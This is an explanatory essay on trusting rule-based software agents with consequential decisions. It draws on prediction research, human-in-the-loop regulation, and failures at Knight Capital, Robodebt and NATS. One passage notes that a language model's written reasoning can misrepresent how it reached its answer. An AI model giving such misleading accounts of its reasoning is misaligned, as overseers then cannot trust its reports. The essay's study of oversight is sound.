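# Can deterministic software agents be trusted with consequential decisions, and when should people stay in the loop?

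## What is a deterministic software agent, and what does trusting one involve?

A deterministic software agent is a program that acts by itself and always gives the same output for the same input and state. Most follow rules that people wrote beforehand. They pay invoices, block bank cards, calculate benefits and reject loan applications, and organisations relied on them long before language models existed. A manager can read the rules and get the same answer each time they run the same case. Whether that is enough reason to let the software act alone depends on several ideas that people often confuse, and a small example helps to distinguish them.

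### Deciding a refund

An online shop's published policy lets anyone return an item within 30 days of receiving it and get the price back. A programmer turns the policy into five lines of code. The computer checks the lines in order and stops at the first one that applies.

```
1. IF this order already had a refund    THEN refuse
2. IF the price is above $200            THEN send the claim to a clerk
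3. IF the item has not come back         THEN refuse
4. IF days since delivery > 30           THEN refuse
5. OTHERWISE                             pay the refund
```

This agent, which moves money, is rule-based, meaning that it acts by following explicit conditions that people wrote. The glossary entry *rule-based methods* in Artificial Intelligence for Human Computer Interaction describes the general form of a rule, in which the "if" part combines simple features and the "then" part is either a conclusion or an action, such as moving an email to the spam folder.

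The order of the lines matters because the program applies the first one that matches. A $500 armchair returned on day 45 goes to a clerk, since line 2 comes before line 4. If the two lines were swapped, the program would refuse the return. DTRules' *Deterministic Rules*, the documentation for rule-running software, describes the same first-match convention, along with a stricter kind of table that will not compile unless it covers every combination of conditions. A complete table guarantees that each claim gets an answer, but not that the answer is the one the firm wanted.

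The phrase "in the same state" matters because a program's response can depend on earlier events as well as on its input. *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey of how computer scientists represent time, calls a system deterministic when its current state and its input together fix its next state. Its example is a light button: if the light is off, pressing the button can only turn it on. The refund program's state is its record of past payments. If a customer sends in the same kettle claim twice, the program pays the first time and refuses the second, but it is still deterministic because the record has changed. The date is harder to classify, because an identical claim succeeds on day 30 and fails on day 31. Lee (2021), in *Determinism*, points out that whether a model is deterministic depends on how one defines its inputs and its behaviour. The refund program is deterministic if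 the date counts as an input, but looks erratic if the date is left out. DTRules advises programmers to supply all the data as input and not to read outside sources while the rules run. A firm that does this and keeps the inputs can replay a disputed case exactly.

Now suppose the shop worries about people who wear out goods and then return them. It could use a statistical formula, a fixed equation, fitted to past cases, that turns facts about a case into a prediction. With invented numbers, it might look like this:

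$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}, \qquad z = -3 + 0.9 \times (\text{claims in the past year}) + 0.004 \times (\text{price in dollars})$$

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the claim is an abuse of the policy. A customer with two claims in the past year and a $150 item gets *z* = −0.6 and *p* of about 35%. With four claims, *p* rises to about 77%. The shop picks a cut-off, say 50%, and sends every claim above it to a clerk. A computer found the 0.9 by fitting the formula to old cases. Once the numbers stop changing, the formula is just as deterministic as the five lines. Unlike them, it estimates a probability, so even a well-made formula can be wrong about an honest customer who happened to buy four faulty kettles.

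Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) defines a language-model agent as a model that directs its own steps and its own use of tools, "rather than following a fixed script". Suppose a customer asks for a refund because their kettle leaks, and mentions that they have thrown away the box. The agent reads the message, looks up the order, finds the policy, works out whether the leak changes anything and calls the payment tool. It can take the leak into account, which the five-line program cannot. However, two runs on the same message can end differently, mostly because the software picks its words partly by chance. A firm can surround such an agent with fixed checks, meaning ordinary code that permits or blocks an action according to set conditions, whatever the model proposes.

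### Repeatable, correct, explainable, safe

Suppose the programmer made a mistake in line 4 and counted the 30 days from the order date instead of the delivery date. A customer orders a kettle on 1 March, receives it on 13 March and returns it on 7 April. That is 25 days after delivery, so the policy entitles the customer to a refund. The program counts 37 days and refuses. Because it is deterministic, it will wrongly refuse this claim every time it runs.

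Calling the program wrong requires comparing it with a specification, a statement of what the system is supposed to do. Here the specification is the returns policy. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes failures in which a system departs from its specification, as the kettle program does, from failures in which the specification itself misdescribes the job. Suppose the programmer fixes line 4, and then the manufacturer recalls the kettle as a fire hazard 40 days after delivery. The policy doesn't mention recalls, so the program refuses the refund exactly as the policy requires, though the firm surely never meant that. Checking the code against the policy would catch the order-date mistake but not the missing recall clause, because that takes a person who asks whether the policy is any good.

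A program can accurately explain a decision that is wrong. The faulty program can print "refused under line 4: more than 30 days", which is a true account of how it reached a false result. A clerk who knows the policy might spot the mistake in a minute from that account. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, note that older expert systems exposed their reasoning as rules that people could inspect, while a language model's written reasoning can misrepresent the process behind its answer even when the answer is right. Errors in rule-based agents are therefore easier to find, but the rules still contain whatever errors their writers made.

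Avižienis and colleagues define safety as the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings. The faulty refund program is fairly safe because line 2 keeps it from handling large sums, and a wrong refusal costs a customer the price of a kettle. If line 4 were corrected but line 2 deleted, the program would follow the returns policy more closely but be less safe, because it would pay out $40,000 if a clerk typed that instead of $40.

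Sellers of deterministic software sometimes claim accuracy and explainability together. In *Beyond Probability*, written for the vendor Rainbird, Duez describes deterministic agents as giving precise and explainable decisions, and recommends them where accuracy and transparency are essential. The design makes the decisions explainable, since every conclusion traces back to knowledge that somebody wrote down and approved, but their accuracy depends on whether that knowledge is true, complete and up to date.

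### What an error rate is a rate of

Suppose the shop receives 1,000 claims a month, and in 50 of them a slow parcel triggers the order-date slip. The program's error rate is 5%, but no single claim has a 5% chance of going wrong, because the program will always get those 50 wrong and the other 950 right. The error rate depends on which claims happen to arrive.

Compare a language-model agent that goes wrong on any given claim one time in twenty. It too makes about 50 mistakes a month, but on different customers each time. Both cases fit one formula. If *P(x)* is the share of claims of type *x*, and *e(x)* is the chance of an error on a claim of that type, then

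$$\text{error rate} = \sum_x P(x)\, e(x)$$

For a deterministic system, *e(x)* is always 0 or 1, provided *x* includes everything the program reads, but for a system that varies between runs it can be anything in between. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that test accuracy alone does not show whether an agent fails predictably on particular tasks or fails at random at the same rate.

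This difference makes the deterministic agent's error easier to find and fix. One test with a slow parcel exposes the order-date slip, and correcting one line fixes it permanently. With the varying agent, a tester could run the same claim ten times and, if the runs are independent, still have a 60% chance of seeing no error. But a customer whom the varying agent wrongly refuses can ask again and will probably succeed, whereas the deterministic agent will refuse the customer with the slow parcel every time until someone corrects the error.

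A deterministic agent's error rate can also change when its code does not. If the courier has a bad winter and slow parcels trigger the slip in 200 claims out of 1,000, the error rate rises from 5% to 20%. Pan and colleagues argue that a claim about reliability, meaning how dependably a system does what it should, needs a definition of failure, a statement of the operating conditions, and evidence, which stays valid only while those conditions remain materially the same. "This program is 95% accurate" is therefore incomplete, because it omits that the accuracy was measured on last autumn's parcels.

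### Consequential decisions

A consequential decision is one that can seriously affect someone's money, health, liberty, rights or safety, or that is hard to reverse. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) uses the same term for decisions about a person's access to education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It excludes low-stakes routine matters such as customer service triage. The kettle claim is not consequential, because wrongly refusing it is only a nuisance, but much the same five lines would be making consequential decisions if an insurer used them on claims for hospital bills.

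That test depends little on how sophisticated the software is. Colorado's definition covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output that people use to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual, with exceptions for things like calculators and for spreadsheets that need human analysis. The European Union's definition depends on the technique the software uses. Under the European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), programs that only execute fixed human-written rules are not AI systems, so the EU's AI Act does not cover them. The guidelines also exclude logistic regression, the type of formula in the refund example. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* disputes this, arguing that the Act covers logistic regression when it helps decide, for instance, who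 is eligible for public assistance. Colorado's approach seems better for the people affected, because a refusal of benefits does them the same harm whichever technique produced it.

### Where the people stand

A human in the loop must approve a decision before it takes effect. In the shop, the program proposes a refund and a clerk approves it. A human on the loop watches the system act by itself and can stop it. In the shop, the program issues refunds while a supervisor follows a live list and can halt them. With humans out of the loop, nobody watches the system act, so the shop first learns of a problem from a complaint or a shortfall in its accounts.

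One system can mix these arrangements. Line 2 of the refund program puts a clerk in the loop only for refunds above $200. Anthropic's products let users choose whether each type of action is always allowed, needs approval, or is blocked. A shop might let an agent read order records freely, require approval for payments, and block changes to bank details.

People also move from one way of supervising an agent to another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people supervise Claude Code, the company's programming agent. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. This looks like a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in, though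 we can't tell from these figures whether people stepped in at the right moments.

A process can be described as having a human in the loop when it does not. The European Commission observes that a recommendation becomes a decision once something applies it automatically, so a clerk whose screen accepts every proposal by default is out of the loop. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California's rules, which take effect on 1 January 2027 alongside Colorado's, count a human as involved only if that person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the result. Colorado's standard for "meaningful human review" also requires the reviewer to be trained, consider the primary evidence and not default to the system's output.

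### What a manager needs to know

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, so a manager can trust a system for good reasons or bad ones. They judge a system's dependability by its ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. To match trust to dependability, the manager has to find out how often the system errs and how bad the errors are. Since every system will make some errors, the manager also has to know whether anyone can stop or undo them.

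How often an agent errs depends on what counts as an error, and the obvious records can miss some kinds of error. Customers whom the refund program wrongly refuses may complain, but those it wrongly pays will not. A shop that counts complaints will therefore find hardly any of the wrongful payments, so it needs to check a sample of all decisions, including those that drew no complaint. Errors also need not involve payments. Pan and colleagues list among recent failures the Air Canada chatbot that gave inaccurate information about bereavement fares.

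The severity of errors needs its own measurement because averages hide it. Fifty wrong refusals a month at $60 each cost $3,000, or $36,000 a year. A single $40,000 typing error costs more than that, yet would barely change the error rate. Rabanser and colleagues therefore measure how often an agent breaks its constraints separately from how much harm results, and they leave safety out of their overall reliability score so that a good average cannot hide a rare disaster.

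Some actions are easier to undo than others. The shop can pay a refused customer later if the customer is still asking, but money sent to a fraudster is much harder to get back. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the nearly one million agent actions it sampled appeared irreversible, and gave sending an email to a customer as an example. Claude classified the actions with a limited view of the systems around them, so the estimate may be off. Nearly half of the actions were also in software engineering, where someone can usually restore an earlier version of a file. An agent that mainly pays people and writes to them would take irreversible actions far more often.

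## Do fixed rules decide better than people?

An error rate is of little use to a manager without another to compare it with. A refund program that gets 5% of claims wrong is worth having if the clerk who would otherwise do the job gets 8% wrong, but not if the clerk gets 2% wrong. Psychologists were comparing people with fixed rules in this way before firms had computers to run such programs. People seldom outperformed the rules, though doctors have done better than most.

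### From Meehl to Grove

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of forecasting from facts about a person. In the first, a clinician reads the file, perhaps talks to the person, and forms a judgement. In the second, which later writers call mechanical prediction, a clerk enters the facts into a formula or looks them up in a table. The second method is deterministic even when done with pencil and paper, because any clerk who follows it correctly gets the same answer.

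Meehl collected between 16 and 20 studies, depending on how strictly one counts, in which clinicians and formulas had predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a parolee would offend again or how a student would do in training. The clinicians were clearly more accurate in at most one. In one of the studies, Theodore Sarbin (1943) compared predictions of first-year students' grades at the University of Minnesota. The formula used two numbers, the student's high school rank and aptitude test score. The counsellors had both numbers, further test results and an interview with the student, but their predictions were no more accurate.

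Perhaps the formulas won only because a statistician had tuned their weights. Robyn Dawes, another American psychologist, tested this idea in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) by throwing the tuned weights away. Dawes measured every fact by how many standard deviations it lay above or below the average, reversed the sign of any fact that counted against the person, and added up the results:

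$$\text{score} = z_1 + z_2 + \dots + z_k, \qquad z_i = \frac{x_i - \text{average}_i}{\text{standard deviation}_i}$$

In one of Dawes's data sets, graduate students at the University of Illinois predicted the first-year grades of 90 psychology students from ten facts about each. On average, their predictions correlated 0.33 with the real grades, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. The equal-weight sum of those facts correlated 0.60. A formula with fitted weights correlated only 0.57 when tested on students outside the group used to fit it, because weights fitted to a small group partly reflect chance patterns in that group.

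A medical formula shows how little the exact weights can matter. *Methodological standards for the development and evaluation of clinical prediction rules* (Cowley, Farewell and colleagues, 2019) reproduces a formula for the risk of nausea and vomiting after an operation. It adds 1.27 if the patient is a woman, 0.78 if the patient takes opioids afterwards, 0.72 for a non-smoker, and 0.65 for a history of such nausea or of motion sickness. A higher total means a higher risk. A nurse could ignore the weights and count how many of the four factors apply. The heaviest factor adds 1.27 and the two lightest together add 1.37, so any patient with two factors has a higher total than any patient with one. Likewise, three factors always outweigh two, and four outweigh three. The nurse's count therefore creates some ties but never reverses the formula's ranking of two patients.

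Still, Cowley and colleagues advise against adding up risk factors that were each studied separately. Two factors can overlap, as age and years since retirement do, and the sum then counts the same thing twice. Dawes's method also depends on someone knowing which facts matter and in which direction. He thought experts were good at judging this but bad at adding the facts up.

*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, by William Grove and colleagues (2000), is the best-known meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier research) on this question and covers 136 studies. Predictions made by fixed rules were about 10% more accurate on average than experts' predictions. The rules were clearly more accurate in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, and the experts were in 6% to 16%. In roughly half, neither was clearly better. The experts' experience made little difference, and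 they did worse relative to the rules when they had interview data.

These results favour formulas, but not overwhelmingly. At least as many of the 136 studies showed a tie as showed a clear win for the formula. When there is a tie, the formula is still cheaper, because applying it to another case costs almost nothing. Many people continue to prefer the human judge even when the formula does better.

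More importantly, researchers had fitted most of the formulas in these studies to past outcomes, or had at least chosen facts that they had reason to think were predictive. But a programmer copied the refund program's five lines from a policy, and nobody has checked whether 30 days or $200 is a sensible cutoff. Grove's average is not evidence for a hand-written rule until someone has compared that rule's decisions with what happened afterwards.

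### Why a crude rule can win

Unlike people, a formula weighs the same facts the same way each time. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe a test in which an insurance company's underwriters, who set the price of policies, independently priced policies for the same customers. The company's executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55% of the pair's average. At that rate, if one underwriter quotes a customer $7,250, another might quote $12,750.

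Kahneman and colleagues call this scatter noise, and they call an average error in one direction bias. A standard measure of error, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared mistakes, and it splits exactly into the two:

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{noise}^2$$

Here noise is the standard deviation of the errors. Suppose claims adjusters' estimates of repair costs are $200 too high on average, with noise of $2,000. A crude rule's estimates are always $1,000 too high.

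$$\text{people: } 200^2 + 2{,}000^2 = 4{,}040{,}000 \qquad \text{rule: } 1{,}000^2 + 0^2 = 1{,}000{,}000$$

The rule's bias is five times the adjusters', but its mean squared error is about a quarter of theirs. Squaring gives large errors more weight, so an adjuster's $4,000 error adds sixteen times as much to the total as the rule's constant $1,000 error. The rule would do worse than the adjusters only if its constant error exceeded about $2,010, the square root of their mean squared error of 4.04 million.

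Whether this way of scoring suits the job depends on what the insurer wants. Over 1,000 claims the rule overpays by $1 million, while the adjusters overpay by only about $200,000 because most of their mistakes cancel out in the company's accounts, though some customers get $3,000 too little. An insurer that cared only about its total payout would do better with the adjusters, but one that wanted to get each claim right would do better with the rule, and better still if a programmer took $1,000 off every answer. No single correction like that removes the adjusters' scatter, but averaging reduces it. If five adjusters estimate each repair independently and the company takes the mean, the noise term falls to a fifth of its size and the score drops to 840,000. That is better than the uncorrected rule's score, but it takes five times the labour.

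In practice, rules are rarely wrong by the same amount every time. A rule that prices a roof by its area will give estimates that are too high for simple roofs and too low for complicated ones. To find such errors, someone has to compare the estimates with the final bills.

Dawes also had fairly direct evidence that inconsistency makes people less accurate. Researchers fitted a formula to each Illinois judge's own predictions. The formula reproduced the judge's opinions about what mattered and applied them identically to every student. The formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.50 with the real grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges' predictions, although the formulas used no information that the judges lacked.

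### Doctors hold their own

*A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) covers 31 studies that compared doctors' judgments with the results of a diagnostic rule for the same patients. Most of the rules were statistical formulas, and the review included only rules that researchers had tested on a different population from the one used to develop them.

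A doctor or a rule clears patients by classing them as free of the disease, and those patients may then avoid further tests. The 46 comparisons measured the share of all patients cleared and the share of cleared patients who had the disease after all. In 36 comparisons, doctors and rules missed disease at similar rates, and in nine of those the rules did better because they cleared more patients. The rules missed more disease in eight comparisons and less in two, but in both of those two they also raised more false alarms. No rule missed less disease than doctors while also clearing more patients.

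Studies of pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung, suggest where many of the differences come from. Three of the studies in the review, Runyon and colleagues (2005), Kline and colleagues (2008) and Kabrhel and colleagues (2009), took place in emergency departments and counted a doctor as clearing a patient if the doctor put the chance of a clot below 15%.

| Study | Judged by | Patients cleared | Clots among those cleared |
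|---|---|---|---|
| Kabrhel, 7,940 patients | Doctors | 68% | 3.1% |
| | Wells score | 69% | 3.2% |
| Runyon, 2,477 patients | Doctors | 69% | 2.6% |
| | Charlotte rule | 88% | 4.2% |
| Kline, 8,138 patients | Doctors | 67% | 3.0% |
| | PERC rule | 24% | 1.3% |

The doctors' figures hardly change from one study to the next. The Charlotte rule clears more patients than they do and misses more clots, while PERC, a list of eight yes-or-no criteria, clears fewer and misses fewer. The rules are better described as more or less cautious than doctors, rather than more or less accurate. In Kline's study, following PERC instead of the doctors would have sent about 3,500 more people for tests and caught about 140 more clots, or one for every 25 extra people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful the tests are and how dangerous a missed clot is. Sanders and colleagues also attribute the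 differences between doctors and rules mainly to different cut-offs, and say that the better method for a given disease depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. The refund shop made this kind of choice when it picked 50% as the score that sends a claim to a clerk.

One reason doctors and the Wells score match closely is that the score includes the doctor's own judgement. It adds three points if the doctor considers a clot at least as likely as any other diagnosis, which is enough by itself to put a patient over the cut-off of two in Kabrhel's study.

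Doctors did much better here than Grove's average would suggest, perhaps partly because they had collected their facts in a structured way in 33 of the 46 comparisons, sometimes including the facts used in the rule. That may have made their judgements steadier than usual. Emergency doctors also tend to learn within hours whether they were right about a clot, whereas a counsellor who predicts a student's grades waits a year. The review's method matters too, because it counted two rates as similar when a statistical test found no clear difference, and small studies often miss real differences.

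Sanders and colleagues judged 27 of the 31 studies to have a high or unclear risk of bias on at least two counts. When researchers worked out a rule's answer afterwards from records, it was often impossible to tell whether they already knew the diagnosis. Knowing it would make the rules look more accurate, so correcting for this would probably make the doctors look slightly better by comparison.

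Randomised trials can show what happens once a clinic adopts a rule, which comparing its answers with clinicians' cannot. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) covers 27 such trials, in which chance determined whether patients received care with or without a rule. In five trials on sore throats, rules cut antibiotic prescriptions by 14% (margin of error 1% to 25%). In five trials on suspected appendicitis, needless operations fell by an estimated 32%, but the margin ran from a 57% fall to an 8% rise, so there may be no benefit. Three trials on feverish children found no improvement in the process of care. Few of the trials reported how patients fared, and most of the 27 had a high or uncertain risk of bias on at least three of six counts.

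Rules sometimes helped for reasons other than better prediction. Emergency staff use the Ottawa Ankle Rule to decide which ankle injuries need an X-ray, and one trial found that clinicians ordered fewer X-rays when they used it alongside an examination. According to Cowley and colleagues, clinicians before the rule had ordered many X-rays that showed no fracture, even though most of them had thought a fracture highly unlikely. Their predictions were already right, so the rule presumably helped by giving them a reason not to order an X-ray.

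In many of the trials, doctors could overrule the formula. But two Argentine trials of a score for bacterial pneumonia, by Torres and colleagues (2014) and Ferrero and colleagues (2015), applied the score's recommendation to every patient, which is close to letting a rule decide alone. Across these two and a third pneumonia trial, rules reduced antibiotic prescribing without unfavourable outcomes. These results are encouraging, but they cover one disease and one decision, and clinicians still examined every patient.

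### The broken leg

Meehl, who did more than almost anyone to promote formulas, also made the classic argument for overruling them. Suppose a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer learns that the professor has just broken a leg and is in a cast. Any sensible person would abandon the 90% estimate. The formula omits broken legs because they are too rare to show up in records of cinema visits, but this one will almost certainly keep the professor at home. The kettle recall in the refund shop is a similar case.

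The usual reply is that people who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions. Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued this about clinicians in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). They described a study by Leli and Filskov in which a formula for detecting signs of brain damage was right in 83% of new cases, while experienced clinicians who saw the formula's answer before giving their own were right in 75%.

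The arithmetic of overriding is harsh. When the prediction is a yes or a no, each override either turns a wrong answer into a right one or turns a right answer into a wrong one. If a person overrides *n* cases, and the formula was wrong in a share *q* of them, the number of correct answers changes by

$$nq - n(1-q) = n(2q - 1)$$

This is positive only when *q* is above one half. If a formula is right in 800 cases out of 1,000, a person who spots ten real broken legs and overrides only those raises the total to 810. Suppose a second person overrides the same ten and also 90 ordinary cases that merely look special. The formula would have been right in about 72 of those 90 and wrong in about 18, so the second person corrects 28 answers, spoils 72 and finishes with 756. That person will probably remember the ten good catches, but the 72 spoiled answers may never be discovered.

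The reply is persuasive about hunches but is a weak answer to the original example. A cast on the leg is a fact that anyone can check, and it nearly decides the outcome by itself, unlike a clerk's sense that a customer sounds honest. A shop could therefore let clerks overrule the refund program only if they write down the fact that justifies it. If "manufacturer's recall" keeps appearing in the notes, the programmer can add a rule for recalls, though a person still has to notice the first one.

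### Predicting and acting

Almost all of this evidence concerns predictions of outcomes that researchers had defined in advance, such as a student's grades or a clot on a scan. An agent has to do more than predict. In most of the studies, somebody had already collected and organized the facts, often a clinician at the bedside. The refund program has to work with whatever the courier's computer sends it, and if the delivery date is missing, it can't apply even a good rule about delivery dates.

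Tests on old records also don't show how people will respond to a rule. Once customers learn that a clerk reads only claims above $200, a dishonest customer can split a $300 claim into two claims of $150. A formula that did well on last year's claims may do badly once people work out how it operates. Old records are incomplete, too. A university knows the later grades only of applicants it admitted, so comparing a formula with an admissions committee reveals little about the applicants the committee rejected.

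Some decisions cannot be checked against later events. A scan can confirm a clot, but nothing that happens after day 40 will prove that a customer with a recalled kettle deserved the money. That depends on what the firm owes its customers. The comparisons from Meehl to Grove all needed an outcome to score against, so they are of little help with such decisions.

Cowley and colleagues rank clinical decision rules by the evidence behind them. A rule that researchers have only derived from data is at the lowest level, and clinicians should generally not use it yet. If a rule has predicted accurately across varied hospitals and patients, clinicians can be confident in its predictions. The top levels require a study showing that using the rule improved decisions, first in one setting and then in several. By that standard, researchers had shown that most of the formulas that beat people in Grove's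 tally predicted well, but not yet that using them made anyone better off.

### A newer opponent

In October 2026, *Science* published a comparison between doctors and the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO), which Microsoft AI had tested on simulated patients. Microsoft AI announced the result in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The rules in the Sanders reviews start from a fixed list of facts, whereas MAI-DxO selects which facts to obtain. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), it uses a simulated panel of clinical experts to select questions about the patient's history, order tests based on the answers, and keep revising its hypotheses.

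EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of 304 complex cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians found it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. MAI-DxO scored 80% on more typical emergency cases, and physicians scored 47%.

Those gaps are far wider than any of Grove's averages. Doctors' scores on the harder set rose from 22% to 36% with reference books, which suggests that it partly tests knowledge of rare diseases. Microsoft also compared the system with individual physicians, not teams of specialists. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary practice, so the 33-point gap there is more informative. Both sets were simulations, so they don't show whether real patients would get better treatment.

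MAI-DxO coordinates language models instead of following fixed rules, so the result is not evidence for fixed rules. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the system, describes this coordination and reports that it raised the models' accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points in tests. Two runs on the same patient may take different paths, so a hospital cannot work out MAI-DxO's decisions in advance from a short list of criteria, as it can with PERC's eight. However, PERC does not help diagnose a patient whose problem is something other than a clot. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston in which real patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those physicians reach independently.

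## What happens when fixed-rule software acts without approval?

Hardly any of the studies that compared people with formulas let the formula act by itself. Trading firms, benefit offices and air traffic services have long let software act by itself, and official investigators have reconstructed several cases in which this went badly wrong. In three of the best documented, the machines worked and the programs ran as written. The harm came from what people had written or left in place.

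### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was an American broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Some of its orders went through a router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, this router cost the firm more than $460 million, as the US markets regulator, the SEC, explains in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

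Knight's router contained a function called Power Peg, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to a different place in the router's code. After that change, Power Peg had no way to stop when an order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

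In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. It wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order. A "yes" had once switched on Power Peg but was now meant to switch on the new code. Knight installed this code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the router's eight servers. No procedure required a second person to check the work, so nobody noticed.

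When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending out small orders for customers whose orders were already complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that they were complete but did not send this information to the router. In about 45 minutes, the 212 customer orders that went through Power Peg produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of others.

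Starting at 8:01 that morning, an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system sent a group of Knight's staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building in one account as soon as the market opened. But their monitoring screen had no automatic alerts, did not show each account's limit, and fell behind when trading was heavy. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to anything that could stop an order. If the unwanted positions grew steadily to their final total of $6.65 billion, they passed $2 million within the first second.

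Knight's technicians then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt they undid the latest change, usually a sensible first step with software, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This left those servers with Power Peg, so flagged orders began to trigger it there as well.

The router was still deterministic, but it would have looked erratic to anyone who did not know that the servers held different code, just as the refund program looks erratic when its date is left out.

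The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the event. It also described an earlier warning in October 2011, when a Knight trading desk kept using test data after a weekend exercise and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. According to the SEC (2013) announcement, the firm agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the findings.

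### Robodebt

Unlike Knight's router, which bought without limit when nobody at the firm wanted it to, an Australian government system did the calculation its department had asked for. In 2015 the Department of Human Services began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid since 2010–11. According to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, the system averaged a person's yearly income and applied the average to benefits paid fortnightly.

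An example with invented figures shows what is wrong with this. Suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150. A student earns nothing for 13 fortnights and correctly receives $500 each time. The student then finds a job at $2,000 a fortnight and correctly receives nothing for the other 13. The year's income is $26,000, or $1,000 a fortnight on average. Someone who really earned $1,000 would be entitled to

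$$500 - 0.5 \times (1{,}000 - 150) = 75 \text{ dollars}$$

The program therefore calculates an overpayment of $425 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits and bills $5,525 to a student who owes nothing. Averaging works for people who earn the same amount every fortnight but fails for people with irregular work, who are especially likely to need benefits for part of a year.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that the scheme's use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful. According to passages of the report quoted in the legal magazine LSJ, officials had previously averaged incomes "relatively seldom", usually with the recipient's agreement and alongside other information that made the result more trustworthy. Robodebt dropped those protections and was meant to apply averaging to more than 850,000 cases.

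The program followed its specification exactly, and the fault was in the specification, as with the returns policy that left out recalls. Raymond Sun, a lawyer quoted by IDM, took the report's basic message to be that there should have been a human in the loop. But a human would have helped only if they had the student's payslips and the authority to reject the averaging method. A clerk who only checked that each debt followed from the averaging rule would have approved the student's $5,525 debt.

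APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview by Australia's financial regulator, records that the public was heavily criticising Robodebt by the end of 2016, yet the government continued the scheme until November 2019. Knight's staff had a financial reason to stop their router, because each bad trade cost the firm money, whereas Robodebt's false debts appeared in the government's accounts as savings. The government expected to collect more than A$1 billion. Mortgage Business reports a final total of A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

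### One flight plan, two computers

At 8:32 on the morning of 28 August 2023, a British air traffic computer received the plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Within 20 seconds, both the computer and its backup had stopped processing flight plans. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces the events of those 20 seconds.

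A flight plan lists the waypoints, or named positions, along a route. Before a plan reaches NATS, the company that runs Britain's air traffic control, a European system adds more waypoints. The NATS program then has to find the part of the route that lies in British airspace. For this flight, it found the entry point and searched for the exit point. It rejected two of the added waypoints because they were not in the airline's original plan. The next candidate was Deauville in France, whose code is DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which the aircraft would pass long before it reached Britain. As a result, the program placed the flight's exit from British airspace before its entry.

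The designers had built the program to disconnect itself when it encountered such nonsense, so that it could not pass corrupt data to controllers. It did so, and the backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected itself as well.

A backup normally helps because two machines seldom break down together. If each is out of order on one day in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, both will be out on only one day in a million. But identical deterministic programs don't fail independently, because any input that stops one will stop the other. NATS had given its two computers separate rooms and power supplies, which protects against fires and power cuts, and both NATS and the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, said the backup was mainly for hardware faults. Frequentis agreed in hindsight that the backup should not have been designed to receive a plan that had just stopped the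 first computer.

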